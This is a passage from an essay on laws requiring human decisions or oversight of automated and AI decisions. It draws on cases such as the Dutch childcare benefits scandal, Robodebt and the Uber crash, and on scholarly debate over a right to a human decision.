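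It is unclear how Article 22C would apply to the liver score. A doctor considers whether the top-ranked patient should accept the organ, which may well count as meaningful involvement in that patient's case. But no human considers the patients the ranking passed over, who are the most likely to want to challenge the decision.

### Keeping machines out

The Supreme Court of India published draft rules on AI in courts for consultation in June 2026, when more than 56 million cases were pending. The draft's central principle, quoted in the blog post *Fifty-Seven Million Cases* (rawveg, 2026), is that AI must remain "strictly subservient to human judgment and judicial authority". Under the draft, no AI may decide a case, pass sentence, assess a witness's credibility or score anyone's risk, including for bail, and no authority may relax these bans. Courts may use AI for work such as scheduling,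 translation and legal research.

This ban goes well beyond leaving the final say with judges, because it also forbids AI advice on bail. If Indian judges make the same mistakes as those in the New York simulation, the ban could keep people in jail who would have been released safely on an algorithm's advice. But it also prevents judges from accepting a risk score without scrutiny.

American courts have set a weaker limit. Aziz Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) cites *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling. Under that ruling, a judge may read a risk score but may not treat it as the determinative factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community.

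Some American states allow health insurers to give AI the final say in approving care, but not in refusing it as medically unnecessary. Under a California law in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may refuse, delay or reduce care on that ground, and they must consider the patient's own history and circumstances. Texas barred automated refusals later that year, and since July 2026 Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to personally review each refusal made on grounds of medical necessity.

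That asymmetry protects patients from one kind of error, because a doctor who reviews only refusals can't turn a correct approval into a harmful denial. If software wrongly approves a scan, the insurer loses some money, but if it wrongly refuses one, the patient may die. The doctor can still confirm a wrong refusal, so the laws help only if she looks closely enough to notice the mistake.

### Oversight without a right

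Article 14 of the EU's AI Act fits none of the three versions. It requires companies to design high-risk systems, such as those that assess credit or welfare claims, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The article doesn't give anyone the right to a human decision, and for most systems it doesn't require a human to look at each case.

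Article 14 also does not apply yet. It was due to cover most high-risk systems from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as credit and welfare, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same, so an agency that uses AI to score benefit claims today may have more than three years to comply.

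The same regulation softened organisations' duty to ensure that staff understand AI, so they now only have to take measures to support that understanding. Users of high-risk systems will still have to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody explains how to do this or who the person should be. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, likewise thinks both EU laws pay too little attention to the quality of oversight.

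### What the rules are for

Whether a rule works depends on what lawmakers wanted from it. Their wording points to different goals:

| Rule | What a human must do | Main stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Step in on request where automation is allowed by contract or consent | Contestability, though the preamble also mentions errors and discrimination |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Step in on request | Contestability |
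| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Be able to overrule or stop the system | Preventing harm to health, safety and rights, which is mostly a matter of accuracy |
| India's draft court rules | Decide every case | Judicial authority, which is closest to accountability |
| US state insurance laws | Make or review every refusal on medical grounds | Accuracy for the individual patient |

The word "dignity" does not appear in Article 22, Article 22C or Article 14, although Shany finds it among the reasons lawmakers have given for the right. Accountability influenced the GDPR's predecessor. In 1992 the European Commission warned that a human might give a computer's output too much weight because it looks so objective, and abdicate her own responsibility. The drafters therefore recognised that a person could sign off on a decision without exercising her own judgment.

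### What a signature achieves

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions that are solely automated, some stress that officials may override the software, and some require human input to be "meaningful". His argument against them goes roughly like this:

1. The policies assume that people can recognise an algorithm's mistakes and correct them.
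2. The evidence suggests that people mostly can't. They accept bad advice, and when they depart from the advice they often make the decision worse.
3. So oversight doesn't reliably protect anyone, but it reassures the public and makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms.
4. It also lets the agencies and companies responsible for an algorithm shift blame to the staff who use it.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm, and to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works, before adopting it. The public would then review the agency's case. This seems right, and it allows for the exceptions. An agency with results like those from the later child-protection trials in Colorado and Pennsylvania could meet his standard, though most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied could not.

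Sometimes the human barely takes part. According to openparliament.ca, a witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that organisations often have someone look at an automated decision for three to five seconds so that they can call it human and avoid regulation, a practice he called "quasi-automation". In 2023 ProPublica reported that licensed doctors at the American insurer Cigna had signed refusals of more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said the process sped up payment for routine tests and did not deny anyone care.

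A signature identifies someone to hold accountable, but it may be the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Madeleine Clare Elish, 2019) compares operators of automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator becomes a *moral crumple zone*, taking the blame for a failure and so protecting the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had little practice doing because automation usually handled it. They lost control, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots received much of the blame, although the design of the aircraft and its automation had helped put them in that position.

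The closest parallel with AI is a 2018 accident in Arizona, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was in control. Prosecutors did not charge Uber but did charge the employee in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. According to police, she had been streaming a television show. That was a failure on her part, so Elish's idea doesn't excuse every operator. But Vasquez's job was to watch a machine that usually needed no help, a task people are known to do badly.

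A moral crumple zone hides a responsibility gap by blaming someone who had little control. A doctor who signs 50 AI decisions an hour could end up in the same position as Vasquez, unless the law also holds responsible the people who set the doctor's quota and chose the software.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax office pays parents an advance towards childcare costs and settles the exact amount later. In 2013, after a widely publicised fraud involving other benefits, politicians wanted stricter checks. The tax office began using a model that learned from past cases to give each application a risk score. One of the factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

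The model sent the applications with the highest scores to an official, who asked the parents for documents such as contracts and proof of payment and then made the decision on their benefit. Under the usual legal definitions, a human had made the decision. But Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the official got no information about why the model had given an application a high score, so she couldn't check the reason for suspecting the family when she reviewed their paperwork.

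Officials, not an algorithm, cast suspicion on many other families. A special team looked for childminding agencies that it thought were helping parents to cheat. In 2014 it stopped payments to about 300 families who used an agency in Eindhoven, treating them as a group before anyone had properly assessed each family's case. Investigators assumed that about 80% of the parents in such cases were cheating and 20% were innocent. The parents often had foreign roots.

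The worst harm came when officials applied an "all or nothing" rule, under which a parent who could not account for part of the costs lost the whole year's benefit. A mother who had received €10,000 and couldn't prove she had paid €500 of her own share might have to return all of it. The tax office classed many parents as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence and refused them the normal repayment plans, and families lost their homes, jobs and marriages.

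Parents could contest these decisions before humans, and many did. Staff who handled the objections applied the same rule, sometimes after long delays. The country's highest administrative court upheld the strict reading of the law until October 2019. A few people did object. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of the Eindhoven parents. That year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax office, also advised her superiors that the office had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents, but her superiors did not follow this advice.

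In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*. The government resigned the next month. The state has since recognised tens of thousands of parents as victims and promised each at least €30,000.

This was only partly the algorithm scandal it is often called. The model helped determine who came under suspicion, and its use of citizenship was discriminatory. But humans wrote the rule that ruined families, applied it, heard the objections and upheld it in court. A random draw would have spread suspicion more evenly but left the punishments just as harsh. Human review failed because the reviewers didn't know why the model had flagged a family and believed the law gave them no power to reduce the debt.

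The case also shows that people outside an agency can expose its failures. A lawyer for the parents, a few members of parliament and several journalists eventually uncovered this scandal, and none of them had to approve the agency's decisions.

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government removed the check that would have caught the errors caused by averaging people's income, whereas Dutch officials checked files but lacked the knowledge or power to help. Previously, if Australian tax records didn't match what a claimant had reported, an officer would often ask the employer for payslips. From 2016 the system contacted people without an officer first checking the mismatch, and claimants had to prove that they owed nothing. The number of letters rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week.

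The right to contest a decision helped some Australians, but it did not correct the system that produced the decisions. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard appeals, ruled in several cases that averaged income could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal his rulings and kept using the method until late 2019.

### A duty to question the advice

British officials who take advice from AI fall outside Article 22C if their own involvement is meaningful. Samiul Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an older rule should apply to them, under which a minister must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The rule comes from a 1976 case about schools in Tameside. A newly elected council had dropped a plan to abolish its grammar schools, which left it little time to select pupils for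 them. Teachers were threatening not to help with the selection, so the education secretary ordered the council to go back to the plan. He lost the case, partly because he had never found out whether the council could manage without the teachers.

Samiul Huq thinks an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation should have to inquire into the system as well as the case. How much she must find out would depend on the statute and on how heavily she relies on the system. Before accepting a fraud score, for example, a benefits agency might need to know whether anyone had tested the score on similar claimants and how often it was wrong. This duty would address automation bias more directly than requiring a signature, because it concerns what the authority knows.

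The duty of inquiry is fairly weak as it stands. In 2014 a court applied it to a dispute over where to rebury King Richard III, and held that judges should intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, even if further inquiries would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig has suggested that courts should be stricter where AI contributes significantly to a decision. Samiul Huq replies that the existing test is adequate, since the more an official relies on a system, the more irrational it is to know nothing about its reliability. Judges may demand more when liberty is at stake. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) describes a recent case suggesting that the home secretary has a stricter duty of inquiry in some decisions to detain migrants.

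The argument is good, but the Dutch case is a reason for caution about how much it would achieve. Dutch law already required authorities to gather the relevant facts before deciding, and the tax office still cut off families without doing so. A duty to inquire protects people only if someone with a lawyer sues and judges are willing to enforce the duty.

### The dispute over the right

Shany argues that the right to a human decision is becoming a new human right, which everybody would hold and states would have to protect. He points to its spread well beyond Europe. A 2021 Chinese law lets people reject a decision that significantly affects them if a machine alone made it, and an African Union treaty containing a similar right came into force in 2023. He thinks the right protects many of the same values as existing rights such as privacy and due process, but is hard to derive from them.

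He also admits that its content is unsettled. Laws differ on which decisions it covers, how much human involvement it requires, and what form it takes. Governments may find it easy to agree on a right that each can define differently. The Dutch parents had human decision-makers, so a right to one would not have protected them unless it also set a standard for what the human must know and be able to do.

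Aziz Huq is more sceptical. He considers four possible grounds for the right:

- Humans might be more accurate across the whole population.
- People might have an interest in taking part and giving reasons.
- Machine decisions might be insufficiently reasoned or tailored to the individual.
- Machine decisions might harm society more widely, for instance by shifting power.

He concludes that none of them supports a *general* right. He also thinks the line between human and machine decisions is blurred, since people design the software and choose its data, so the real question is when humans take part. In one of his examples, an automated background check in Arkansas wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, who was refused housing assistance until one conscientious person looked into it. But in another, Flint, Michigan, gave in to public pressure in 2018 and stopped using a highly effective tool for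 finding defective water pipes, and the people who took over found far fewer of them.

He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a human one. People could enforce this right in court, and it would include protections for due process, privacy and equality. He would not use machines where there is nothing suitable to predict or where a decision involves a moral judgement, so he leaves many trials to humans. He and Shany disagree mainly about decisions on matters such as welfare, hiring and bail.

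In the Dutch scandal, a right of this kind would have let parents challenge the use of citizenship in the risk model, which human review of their paperwork did not address. It would not have changed the all-or-nothing rule. Parents could have faced the same harsh punishment even if the model had perfectly predicted which of them would make a mistake in their records. The right also would not answer Susienka's objection, which holds even when the prediction is sound.

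Adams-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, considers the aims behind Article 22, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and finds that the right has failed on all of them. He proposes involving people before, after and above the decision, instead of relying on someone to approve each one. Before using a system, an agency could consult the people affected and let them object to a factor such as citizenship. After a decision, reviewers with the power to change the result could hear challenges. People overseeing the system could monitor its results and withdraw it, the power that Carney's tribunal lacked.

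His verdict on the right seems somewhat too harsh. The SCHUFA ruling has given Article 22 more force against empty sign-off, and some people do win when they contest a decision. The alternatives have also not been shown to work better. The Dutch parents had a right to object and an ombudsman who investigated, and it still took years to help them. But his approach would at least have put people where they could change the rule itself, which an official reviewing a single file could not do.
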